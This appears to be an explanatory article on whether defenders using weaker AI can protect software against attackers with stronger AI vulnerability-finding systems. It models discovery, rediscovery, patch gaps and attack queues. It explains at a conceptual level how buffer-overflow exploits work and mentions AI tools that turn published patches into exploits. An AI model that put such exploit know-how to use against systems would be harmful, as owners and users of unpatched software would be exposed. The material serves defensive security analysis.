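# Whether weaker AI can secure code against a stronger AI's vulnerability search

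## Finding flaws, fixing them and what a weaker defender means

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. Nearly every large program has some. Attackers look for flaws to break in, and maintainers look for them to make repairs. Since 2024 both have had help from AI systems built on large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text and computer code. The makers of the best systems reserve some of them for selected partners, and heavy use costs more than many software projects can afford. A defender may therefore have to protect its code with a weaker AI than the attacker uses. Whether that can work, and how much weaker the defender's AI can be, depends on what each side has to do, which includes more than finding the flaw.

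### From a mistake to an updated machine

The buffer overflow is one of the oldest kinds of flaw and one of the easiest to understand. The University of Illinois' *Buffer Overflow Attacks* traces the first description to a 1972 US Air Force study and the first notable use to the Morris worm, a program that spread itself between computers in 1988. A buffer is a section of memory that holds data temporarily, such as text a user has just typed. The programming languages C and C++ do not check whether data fits into its buffer. If the programmer also forgets to check, an input that is too long overflows into the adjacent memory.

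The University of Tartu's *Buffer overflows* (2026), an exercise for students of software security, shows this with a small password checker. The program stores text in two buffers that are usually next to each other in memory, and the function that reads the user's input doesn't check whether it fits. If the input is too long, the excess overwrites the second buffer. Most overlong inputs are no use to an attacker, but a well-chosen one lets the attacker in without the password. An input or program that uses a vulnerability in this way is called an exploit. According to the University of Illinois, overflow exploits in larger programs take two main forms: the attacker changes a nearby value that affects what the program does, or changes an address so that the program runs code the attacker has chosen.

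The repair is about one line of code that checks the size of the input and rejects anything that does not fit. This patch exists at first only in the maintainers' own copy of the code. They have to test it and publish a new version, and then everyone running the old version has to install the new one. A flaw is a zero-day while the maintainers do not know about it. Once they know about it or have fixed it, it remains as an n-day on every machine that has not been updated.

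The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it. It is dangerous because a published fix shows anyone who reads it where the flaw was. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reported that Google had uncovered an AI framework built to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them.

### The separate tasks

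People often speak of "finding and fixing" as if it were one or two skills. The overflow's short life already contains eight tasks.

| Task | Finished when | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | the searcher has picked a file or component worth the effort | both sides |
| Spotting the flaw | there is a specific claim about what is wrong | both sides |
| Proving it real | an input triggers the flaw on demand | both sides |
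| Building an exploit | the flaw yields something the owner forbids | attacker |
| Writing a fix | the changed code no longer contains the flaw | defender |
| Checking the fix | old and new attacks fail and the program still works | defender |
| Shipping the fix | users can get the new version | defender |
| Installing it | the machine runs the new version | whoever runs the machine |

The defender has to complete more of the steps in the table than the attacker, and someone else usually has to do the last one. But the number of steps is a poor guide to the effort involved, because an attacker who waits for a patch can skip most of the first two, and a defender can skip the exploit, which may be the hardest step.

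Proof matters because false reports are so easy to produce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* points out that anyone can prompt a language model to find a "problem" in some code, while the maintainers need time and money to respond. A proof of vulnerability shows that the flaw is real. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper on systems that find and repair flaws without human help, defines it as an input that triggers abnormal execution, such as a crash.

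Turning a proven flaw into a working attack takes further work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, notes that one serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox. The browser runs each website inside a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker generally has to chain several exploits to get out. Mozilla's engineers mostly do not build exploits themselves. They assume that certain kinds of memory error are exploitable with enough effort, and spend the time they save on finding and fixing more. AI developers track exploit-building as a separate ability. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to turn bugs into components of an attack and combine them had worried them most, more than its ability to find bugs.

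Tests of "fixing" measure different things depending on where they begin. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes a patching task in which the AI receives the full source code, a working proof of vulnerability, the code that feeds test inputs to the program, and scripts that check whether the program still functions. Somebody has already done the first three tasks in the table. A high score on this test is evidence that the AI can repair a flaw it has been given, but not that it can deal with flaws nobody on its side has found.

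Checking the fix should have its own row too. In one exchange in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a defending AI changed the code and a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. The attacking AI then read the patch and later succeeded anyway. A defender who tests only with the old input cannot tell whether the patch removed the flaw or only blocked that input.

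Some projects have no way to ship fixes and get them installed quickly. The Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) mentions projects that could find and repair their flaws but could not update their users within a reasonable time.

### How an AI agent searches code

Before language models, the main automatic method for finding flaws was fuzzing, in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs, mostly by altering valid ones, and keeps those that make the program crash or hang. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the program, so it takes few resources to run, but it reaches some parts of the code much better than others.

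Human experts find bugs that fuzzers miss by reading the code and reasoning about it. The first attempts to have language models do the same were disappointing. Mozilla had models such as GPT-4 read risky parts of Firefox and report what looked wrong, but got too many false alarms to use the method widely. This changed because models improved and because they were used with a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its actions and checks its results.

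Mozilla's harness starts many copies of the agent on separate virtual machines and gives each one a file to search. It effectively tells each copy that this part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and demonstrate it with a test case. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a function uses a length without checking it. It then writes an input that should trigger the bug if the hypothesis is right, and runs the program on it.

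A crash detector tests the agent's hypothesis. A common one, AddressSanitizer, is a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program. When the program touches memory it should not, AddressSanitizer stops it and reports which access failed and how far out of bounds it went. If the detector reports nothing, the agent revises or drops its hypothesis. If it reports an error, people and tools compare the finding with known bugs, rank it and get it fixed. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, had described the goal two years earlier as a model that reproduces the systematic approach of a human security researcher.

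With this arrangement, how confident the model sounds hardly matters, and the weak point becomes the test for whether a flaw exists. The University of Tartu exercise includes a second version of the password checker in which both buffers come from one larger pool of memory. AddressSanitizer can detect an overflow past the end of the pool but not one from the first buffer into the second, so the same overflow can corrupt the program without triggering an alarm. Other flaws never touch forbidden memory. A program that doesn't check whether a user may open a file will open it without crashing, so a harness needs some other test to detect the flaw. An attacker can test more directly, by seeing whether the attack works.

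### Four ways to be weaker

"Weaker" can mean at least four things, and they do not have the same remedy.

A defender may be weaker because its model is less capable, in which case there may be flaws the model would not find however long it searched. A defender may also be weaker because it gets an equally good model later than the attacker. The capability lag is the number of months between the arrival of the leading model and the day the other side has its equal. During those months the attacker can find flaws the defender cannot. Early-access programmes are meant to reverse the lag by giving defenders the leading model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave chosen companies and organisations Claude Mythos Preview ahead of any general release.

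A defender may also have the same model but *less computing power* to run it. *OSS-CRS* reports that a single run of an automatic find-and-fix system can cost more than $1,000 an hour if nobody caps its budget. Finally, a defender may have *less time*, especially from people who can judge reports and review repairs. An attacker can spend months on a single bug, while the maintainers also have to look after the rest of the program. Money can fix a shortage of computing power and, more slowly, a shortage of people, but it helps with out-of-reach flaws only if it buys a better model.

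The attacker also has an advantage that does not depend on the AI. The October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that one critical flaw can be enough for an attacker, while a defender who wants a guarantee must find and patch them all. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who try thousands of targets and profit even when few attempts succeed, which means that even a mediocre AI is dangerous to software nobody maintains. But the October update also points out that most attacks take several steps, and the defender can detect the attacker at each of them.

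### What the defender has instead

Defenders usually have a program's source code, the version humans write and read, while outsiders often have only the machine instructions made from it. This advantage is smaller than it used to be. Open-source projects publish their code to everyone, including attackers. For closed programs, a writer quoted by LWN (2026) argued in March that no defence now looks weaker than keeping the source secret, because AI agents can reason directly from the machine instructions.

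Defenders gain more from searching new code before anybody else has it. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how, in late 2024, a Google system found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite early enough for the developers to fix it before release. There was no patch gap because no released version contained the flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that this kind of cheap review will favour defence in the long run. It adds that the gain starts small because most of the code now in use was written before such review existed.

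The defender can also change the code, while an attacker has to take the program as it is. Rebuilding a program can remove flaws that nobody has found. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor recalls an old program in which every database query was open to manipulation. The team wrote a single safe function, moved every query to it and banned all other ways of querying, rather than reviewing the queries one by one. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two. The ability to change the code may be the most important of the three assets for a defender with the weaker AI, because using it does not require matching the attacker's search.

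### The period since 2024

Google's Project Zero published its first framework for AI vulnerability research, Project Naptime, in June 2024, and its successor, Big Sleep, followed in November. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and patch flaws on their own. It had $29.5 million in prizes, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report from one of the competing teams. Mozilla began its large AI search of Firefox in February 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day. Firefox 150 came out later that month. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a coming "patch wave" in May. Google's discovery of the AI tool that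 turns patches into exploits was reported on 17 November.

### Three answers

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* took the hopeful view in April 2026 that flaws are finite, so defenders can find and fix them all. It argued that attackers have relied on bugs that machines could not find and humans could find only at great expense, and that AI makes all of them cheap to find. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, provided defenders can patch and get the patches to users quickly (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group accepts that the number is finite and that each fix lowers it by one, but adds that a project could probably never know it had reached zero, and that fixes can introduce new flaws.

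The pessimistic answer is that attackers gain because patching cannot keep up. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected AI to favour attackers in the short term, and observed that it had so far done little for the slow, manual work of repair. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reported that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than by finding them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repair as a queue, in which finding more flaws does not by itself make an organisation safer if usable flaws arrive faster than it can deal with them.

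Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, would rather avoid the race to find flaws by using each discovered flaw as a sign of what to redesign, so that the whole class of flaws disappears. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a written specification, takes this idea further. If the proof is sound and the specification covers what matters, the proved properties hold however strong the attacker's search is. Gaynor concedes that redesign can't eliminate every flaw. A defender still has to search for the rest.

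## What a weaker search leaves for a stronger one to find

Suppose an attacker and a defender search the same program for the same flaws. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker benefits from every flaw it finds that the defender missed. Researchers were already studying versions of this contest in 2002, when the searchers were people and simple tools. More searching on both sides helps the attacker in some versions, helps the defender in others and makes no difference in the rest, mainly because the versions make different assumptions about how hard the flaws are to find. It therefore helps to start from a model that gives each flaw its own difficulty for each side.

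### A model with two searchers

Number the flaws, and call any one of them flaw i. The defender finds it at a rate r_i per unit of effort and the attacker at a rate s_i. A unit of effort might be a day of computing or a thousand runs of an AI agent. If the defender has the same chance of hitting the flaw at every moment of the search, the chance that it has still missed the flaw after effort D is e^(−r_i D). With a rate of 1, that chance is 37% after one unit of effort and 0.7% after five. The chance that the attacker finds the flaw with effort A is 1 − e^(−s_i A). The attacker succeeds when both things happen, so the expected number of successful finds is the product of the two chances, added up over all the flaws:

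Σ e^(−r_i D) × (1 − e^(−s_i A))

This is generous to the defender, because it assumes that every repair works and reaches every machine at once.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 900 are easy for the defender to find, 90 are hard and ten are out of reach. The defender finds the easy flaws at a rate of 1, the hard ones at 0.1 and the out-of-reach ones at 0. The attacker finds the easy and hard flaws ten times faster, finds the out-of-reach ones at a rate of 1, and spends one unit of effort.

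| Flaws | Defender's rate | Attacker's rate | Attacker's finds if D = 0 | If D = 5 | If D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 1 | 10 | 900.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| 90 hard | 0.1 | 1 | 56.9 | 34.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 out of reach | 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| All 1,000 | | | 963.2 | 46.9 | 6.7 |

Five units of defence remove nearly all the easy flaws and leave about 47 for the attacker to find, most of them hard. Fifty units remove the same share of the hard flaws, which the defender finds at a tenth of the rate. About 7 flaws are then left for the attacker, nearly all of them ones the defender can't find. With 500 units the number would fall to 6.3, and no amount of effort would lower it further.

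So more effort can make up for a lack of speed but not for a lack of reach. The difference is larger than the averages suggest, because one flaw may be all an attacker needs. Imagine that this attacker kept its tenfold speed but could find only what the defender can. After 50 units of defence it would have a 32% chance of finding anything at all, and after 100 units about 1 chance in 400. With the ten out-of-reach flaws in the program, its chance of finding at least one is above 99.99% whatever the defender spends. Even a single out-of-reach flaw would give it a 63% chance. (A target like Firefox, where an attacker has to chain several flaws, is harder to break than these figures imply.)

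If the defender can find flaws of a given difficulty, each unit of defence removes a constant fraction of them. It can therefore offset a doubling of the attacker's effort with a fixed extra amount of defence, at most 0.7 divided by the rate at which it finds those flaws. That is 0.7 units for the easy flaws and 7 for the hard ones. For flaws it finds at a rate of 0.001, it is 700 units, and the amount grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

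### What puts a flaw out of reach

Some flaws do have a rate of zero. A harness that accepts only AddressSanitizer's alarms as proof will never confirm the overflow in the second password checker, however many times its agent triggers it. Confirming it requires a different test rather than a better model.

More often the rate is just very low, and the defender can't tell the difference. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran a widely used fuzzer on a collection of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 20 times per program for up to six hours. In every run the fuzzer found the flaw in c-ares, a library for looking up internet addresses, in under twenty seconds, but it never found the ones in the text-layout library HarfBuzz or the colour-management library lcms. Some flaws in the collection take weeks of fuzzing to find, so finding nothing in six hours could mean that the fuzzer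 needs more time or that it is the wrong tool. A defender with a fixed budget has to treat the two cases alike. With 50 units of effort, it has only a 5% chance of finding a flaw whose rate is 0.001 per unit.

A different tool can greatly change the rates. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed, and that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. Different people also notice different bugs. According to Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, it is well known that one person can test a program until it seems very reliable, and a second tester will then quickly find a number of bugs.

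In the example, "weaker" means that the attacker has everything the defender has and more, but real searchers need not differ in this way. A defender could combine a weaker AI with fuzzers, human reviewers and other models to find some flaws that the AI alone would miss. Rebuilding the code would remove other flaws without any search.

### When both sides search harder

The best-known result on this question comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. They asked what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment, for example because better tools become available to everyone. Their model has N flaws, all equally easy to find. Each unit of effort yields one expected discovery until none are left, the two sides' discoveries are independent, and nobody adds new flaws. The expected number of zero-days the attacker acquires is

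min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

or the number of flaws the attacker finds times the fraction the defender has missed.

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets an average of 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. Later the defender has found so many flaws that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare it to building a wall along a border, where a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half a wall because an attacker can concentrate on the gap.

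A weaker defender does worse in the middle of the search. If the attacker always has ten times the defender's effort, the same formula gives the attacker nine of the ten flaws when the defender has found one. The attacker's total then falls steadily, reaching zero when the defender has found all ten. In this model, a defender at any fixed disadvantage in effort eventually wins.

That conclusion depends on what Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation, which means that above some level of investment the defender covers everything. They doubt that this holds for missile defence, where interceptors can miss and get in each other's way, and there they expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. Flaws the defender cannot find also break the condition, although less badly. The attacker's total never falls below the number of these flaws it can find, and it stops rising once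 the attacker has found them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern survives if discoveries overlap or if effort has diminishing returns, but neither change makes a flaw impossible for the defender to find.

Anderson had reached a different answer in 2002, while asking whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. If hiding the code makes every bug, say, seven times harder to find, it slows attackers, but it also slowed the testers before them, who therefore left more bugs to find. Under his assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly.

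In the proof, N is the number of bugs left after t tests and E is the expected number of failures in the next test. The testers fix each bug as they find it, so N falls by E with each test. In the sum N + Et, each test lowers N by E and adds E to Et, and these cancel. The only other change to the sum is the change in E multiplied by t, which is negative because the program fails less and less often. The sum therefore never rises above the number of bugs at the start, so E can never exceed that number divided by t. Anderson then argues that in large systems E stays close to a constant divided by t over a very wide range, so doubling the testing halves the failure rate, however hard or easy the individual bugs are.

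Publishing source code changes how hard flaws are to find for both sides, whereas relying on a weaker AI makes the search harder only for the defender. If every flaw is ten times harder for the defender alone to find, the defender has done a tenth of the effective testing, and the attacker meets ten times as many failures. Testing ten times as much restores the balance, so in Anderson's model the amount of testing a slower defender needs is proportional to the gap in speed. This holds only if the defender is slower by the same factor on every flaw, so it doesn't cover flaws the defender can't find at all.

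In experiments, Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by dividing the times recorded in long runs, so that a discovery after eight hours on one machine became a discovery after one hour on eight. Finding each additional flaw within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor. They also found that twice the machines find the same flaws in half the time, but their method more or less guarantees this.

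The result suggests that an attacker with far more computing power but the same tool gains little. In the paper's example, Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines. It then fuzzes for a month with a hundred times as many, 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer on a hundred times as many machines again, 250 million, should find at most five more. The paper puts the chance that an attacker with only twice Google's enlarged fleet finds anything at 15% or less. This looks too low, because five flaws for a hundredfold increase is about three-quarters of a flaw for each doubling. By the same law, the defender can't remove many more flaws just by adding machines.

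### The spread of difficulty

The three results are consistent once we account for how flaws vary in difficulty. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that all flaws are equally hard to find. Anderson's result implies that each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as many flaws as the next. For example, about as many flaws take 10 to 100 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000. Böhme and Falk use the same kind of spread in the simulation that explains their measurements.

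With this even spread, the sum in the two-searcher model has a simple solution. If each doubling of difficulty contains n flaws and the attacker is m times as fast on all of them, the expected number of successful finds is

n × log₂(1 + mA/D)

If n is 10, an attacker with the same speed and effort as the defender finds 10 flaws that the defender missed. An attacker ten times faster finds about 35, and one a thousand times faster finds about 100. Only the ratio between the two sides matters, so doubling both efforts leaves these counts unchanged, which is Anderson's symmetry. Once the attacker is well ahead, each further doubling of its speed adds only about ten flaws, the pattern Böhme and Falk measured.

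The even spread lasts only until the defender has searched long enough to reach the program's hardest-to-find flaws. Undiscovered flaws then begin to run out, and further effort by both sides favours defence, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted.

At the other extreme, every flaw is hard to find. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who doesn't care which bug it finds needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find around 1,000 bugs, but there is only a 0.1% chance that they include the one the attacker uses. Even a defender with the better AI would struggle here, because the program is at the beginning of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where any increase in effort on both sides helps the attacker.

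None of these models describes AI agents that read code. Böhme and Falk's law describes one fuzzer that draws inputs at random, whereas an attacker with a more capable AI has a different tool rather than more copies of the same one. The models still show which facts matter: how many flaws the program contains, how their difficulty is distributed, and how many the defender can't reach at all.

### Sparse or dense flaws

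Security researchers were arguing about how many flaws software contains long before AI could find them. If flaws are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of what an attacker could find, but if they are dense, one repair hardly matters.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence that years of searching had depleted the pool of vulnerabilities. If they had, discoveries in a given version of a program should have become rarer as the version aged. Using published vulnerabilities from a US government index, he found no clear decline for any of the four operating systems he examined (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

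The practical conclusion was uncomfortable. Because of the patch gap, publishing a fix for a flaw that no attacker would have found creates attacks and prevents none. In Rescorla's basic calculation, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that an attacker would have rediscovered the flaw, C_priv the harm from attacks while it is secret, and C_pub the harm from attacks after it becomes public. If the two kinds of harm are equal, p has to be above one half. With dense flaws p is close to zero. A defender whose AI finds thousands of flaws faces the same calculation whenever its users are slow to update.

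Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* answered him in 2006 with a more carefully built record of one system. They chose OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority, and traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced and repaired them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. The developers repaired 55 of them during the first seven releases and 32 during the next eight. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate was falling, but slowly, since the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the record to 22 years of OpenBSD, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become more secure.

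Rescorla disagreed with Ozment and Schechter more about whether the decline in discoveries was real than about how fast it could be. When he pooled all his data, which he warned would exaggerate any decline, the fitted curve implied that half of the flaws would be found in a little under three years. OpenBSD is good evidence that a pool of flaws can shrink when careful people keep working on the code, but weaker evidence about ordinary software. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching, so discoveries could have become rarer because researchers lost interest in an old program, and new researchers could have hidden a real decline.

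A falling rate of discovery also shows only that searchers are running out of flaws they can find. The decline in OpenBSD between 1998 and 2005 was in flaws that the people and tools of those years could find. The security company AISLE argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each more capable AI model exposes a new set of flaws that nobody could find before. It considers the total finite but nowhere near exhausted. AISLE has a commercial interest in the subject, but its argument follows from the two-searcher model, because a new AI raises the discovery rate for some flaws from zero. The weaker defender can then find almost nothing in a program where the attacker finds many flaws. Repeated AI searches of the same software can test whether this is happening.

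*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses how flaws could be dense in the mathematical sense. Fractions are dense on the number line because there is always another between any two of them. A fixed program on a machine with limited memory has only finitely many possible states, so the comparison can't be exact, but a finite number can still be far too large for any defender to work through.

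### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A defender helps its users most when it fixes a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found. It therefore matters how often two searchers independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. This is one of the few parts of the theory that researchers could try to measure before AI.

Early evidence suggested that rediscovery was uncommon. Rescorla's most generous curve implies that others would find at most about 22% of the remaining flaws within a year, and his data were also consistent with a rate near zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that the most sophisticated study until then was a 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND. They said it supported the view that attackers rarely rediscover what defenders find, though not conclusively.

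Rescorla's calculation assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. In a mailing-list discussion of his paper in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his long experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

Both could be right about different flaws. In the worked example, a defender who spends five units of effort finds 95% of the flaws that the attacker finds. That share falls to 35% if a researcher counts only the hard and out-of-reach flaws, and to zero for the out-of-reach flaws alone. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on where the sample comes from. Reports to a public bug tracker include many flaws that are easy to find, so duplicates should be common. A private stock of flaws that skilled attackers have kept for years should show far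 fewer, because a flaw that somebody else finds and reports drops out of the stock.

A high rediscovery rate can also make a defender overconfident. With 50 units of effort, the defender in the example finds more than 99% of what the attacker finds, but the attacker is still almost certain to find a flaw it can use.

AI may have raised the rate at which separate searches find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimised tools might overlap more in what they find than people working in their own ways, and calculated that more overlap would favour the defender. If attacker and defender use similar models with similar harnesses, a flaw the defender finds should be more likely to be one the attacker would also find than the old rates imply. But this only applies to flaws that both models can find, so it helps a defender with a slower AI more than one with a less capable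 AI.

### New code

All of this concerns a program that stays the same, but most programs in use keep changing. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes, the prediction that high investment favours defence depends on the number of flaws being finite "for any fixed system". Of the 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities that Ozment and Schechter recorded, 53 were introduced in versions released after the study began. The amount of new code was a poor guide to the number of new vulnerabilities. One version changed about 0.4 million lines and introduced 14 of the reported flaws, while another changed 2.2 million, partly by renaming files, and introduced four. Shi and colleagues found that newer developers did not necessarily write safer code, even though both systems in their study were improving overall.

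As new code is added in the worked example, only the out-of-reach flaws accumulate. Suppose each release adds 1% more flaws in the same proportions: nine easy ones, about one hard one, and an out-of-reach one every tenth release. The defender spends five units of effort on each release. It removes almost all the new easy flaws immediately, and over time the number of hard ones falls from 90 to one or two. The number of out-of-reach flaws doubles from 10 to 20 over 100 releases, because the defender never removes any.

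Garfinkel and Dafoe were optimistic on a similar condition, that defenders find most of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones arrive. A defender with the weaker AI can meet that condition for every flaw its AI is able to find and still accumulate a growing backlog of others. That backlog shrinks only when the defender gets a better search, or when somebody rewrites or deletes the code containing the flaws.

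## Models in which attack and patching compete over time

In the search models so far, a flaw disappears from every machine as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, it stays open for a while, and more attackers may learn of it in the meantime. Models of this race require estimates of how fast each side works, but they can be used to estimate how far behind a defender can safely be.

### Flaws that wait while attackers gather

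*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines a queue of flaws awaiting repair with a growing number of attackers around each flaw. The paper's unit of time is arbitrary and is treated here as a week. In its example, new flaws appear at an average rate of 0.8 a week. The defender discovers each flaw at a rate of 0.25 a week, or after four weeks on average. The flaw then joins the queue, where the maintainers repair one flaw at a time at a rate of 1 a week. Since 0.8 flaws arrive each week, the spare patching rate is 0.2 a week. By a standard result about queues, the average time a flaw spends in the queue is one divided by this spare rate, or five weeks.

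Meanwhile, attackers arrive independently at each flaw at a rate of 0.4 a week, and each attacker already there attracts others at the same rate. Each attacker succeeds at a rate of 0.25 a week and then leaves. Apart from independent arrivals, the number of attackers therefore grows by 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 of its own size each week.

Call attacker growth k, the discovery rate d and the spare patching rate s. The expected number of successful attacks on a flaw before its repair is finite only if

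k < d and k < s

The reason is that the crowd grows like e^(kt), while the chance that the defender still hasn't discovered the flaw after time t is e^(−dt). If k is larger than d, the crowd grows faster than long waits become rare. The same applies to time in the queue, with s in place of d. When both conditions hold, the paper's formula simplifies to

n × f × [s² + sd + d² − k(s + d)] / [s × d × (s − k) × (d − k)]

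where n is the rate at which attackers arrive independently and f the rate at which they succeed and leave. For the example this gives 34 successful attacks per flaw. The number is high because the defender's margins over the attackers, s − k and d − k, are only 0.05 and 0.10.

Cosandal and colleagues then suppose that AI makes attackers arrive and attract others twice as fast, and lets the defender discover and patch twice as fast. Attacker growth rises to 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, which exceeds the new discovery rate of 0.50, so the expected number of attacks becomes unbounded. Patching is no longer a problem, because its spare rate has risen to 1.20.

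| | Baseline | Both sides doubled | Attackers also finish twice as fast | New flaws also arrive twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Expected attacks per flaw | 34 | unbounded | 6.6 | 34 |

### What the doubling result depends on

The first two columns are from the paper, and the other two use its formula with different assumptions. In the paper's example, AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive, but each one still takes as long to succeed and leave. Cosandal and colleagues held that time fixed to isolate the other effects, but faster attacks are a large part of what people expect from AI. If attackers finish just over 20% faster, the expectation is finite again. At 30% faster it is close to the original 34, and at twice as fast it is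 6.6.

That improvement is also doubtful, because it arises from attackers leaving for good once they succeed, so faster success leaves fewer of them. An attacker with a working exploit might instead move on to the next machine with the same flaw. We can't tell from the example whether equal progress helps or hurts without knowing what attackers do after they succeed.

If flaws also arrive twice as fast, every rate in the model doubles. Each flaw is again attacked 34 times, but there are twice as many flaws, so attacks per week double. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) had reached this result in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* with a simpler queue, in which a flaw leaves once someone patches or exploits it. Speeding up everything fourfold left the backlog unchanged and raised successful attacks from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Both figures look too low, though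 this doesn't affect the fourfold increase. Before the speedup, five flaws arrive per unit of time and the defender patches at most 2.5, so attackers must exploit at least 2.5.

The defender in the doubled example also divides its effort poorly. Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender that can trade discovery against patching one for one does best when its discovery rate equals its spare patching rate. With the doubled resources, both rates would be 0.85, above the attackers' 0.55, and there would be about four attacks per flaw. But the trade doesn't help with out-of-reach flaws, whose discovery rate stays at zero.

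### What an unbounded average means

Cosandal and colleagues point out that the average is unbounded because of rare flaws that wait unusually long for discovery or repair. By their formulas, a flaw with the median lifetime receives about four attacks in the baseline and fewer than one after the doubling, because the defender fixes it sooner. A flaw at the threshold for the longest-lived 1% receives about 380 attacks in the baseline and 185 after the doubling. The two systems are level, at about 2,400 attacks, only at the threshold for the longest-lived 0.1%. Beyond that the doubled system is worse, by enough to make its average infinite.

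So the result depends on how the model treats extreme cases, where it is least realistic. The number of machines to attack is finite, and thousands of attacks would probably draw the maintainers' attention, but in the model attacks have no effect on how soon the defender discovers the flaw. In the paper's second version of the model, the attackers' ability to attract others fades with time, and the expected number of attacks on a flaw can't exceed e^(λ/β), where λ is the initial rate of attraction and β is the rate at which it fades. With the values in one of the paper's examples, this limit is 148.

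Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source programs and found that very long repair times were much more common than the exponential distribution used by Cosandal and colleagues would predict. If the chance of a long delay falls only as a power of its length, exponential growth in attackers eventually outpaces that decline, however slow the growth. No discovery or patching rate would then keep the average harm finite. A few forgotten flaws can therefore account for most of the harm, and a defender who watches only its typical repair time would miss them.

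### The race from discovery to an updated machine

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models each side's work as a series of steps, with each side attempting one step a week. The attacker has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. The defender has to detect the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the side's AI model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated these probabilities from published test results while playing the roles of five imaginary experts.

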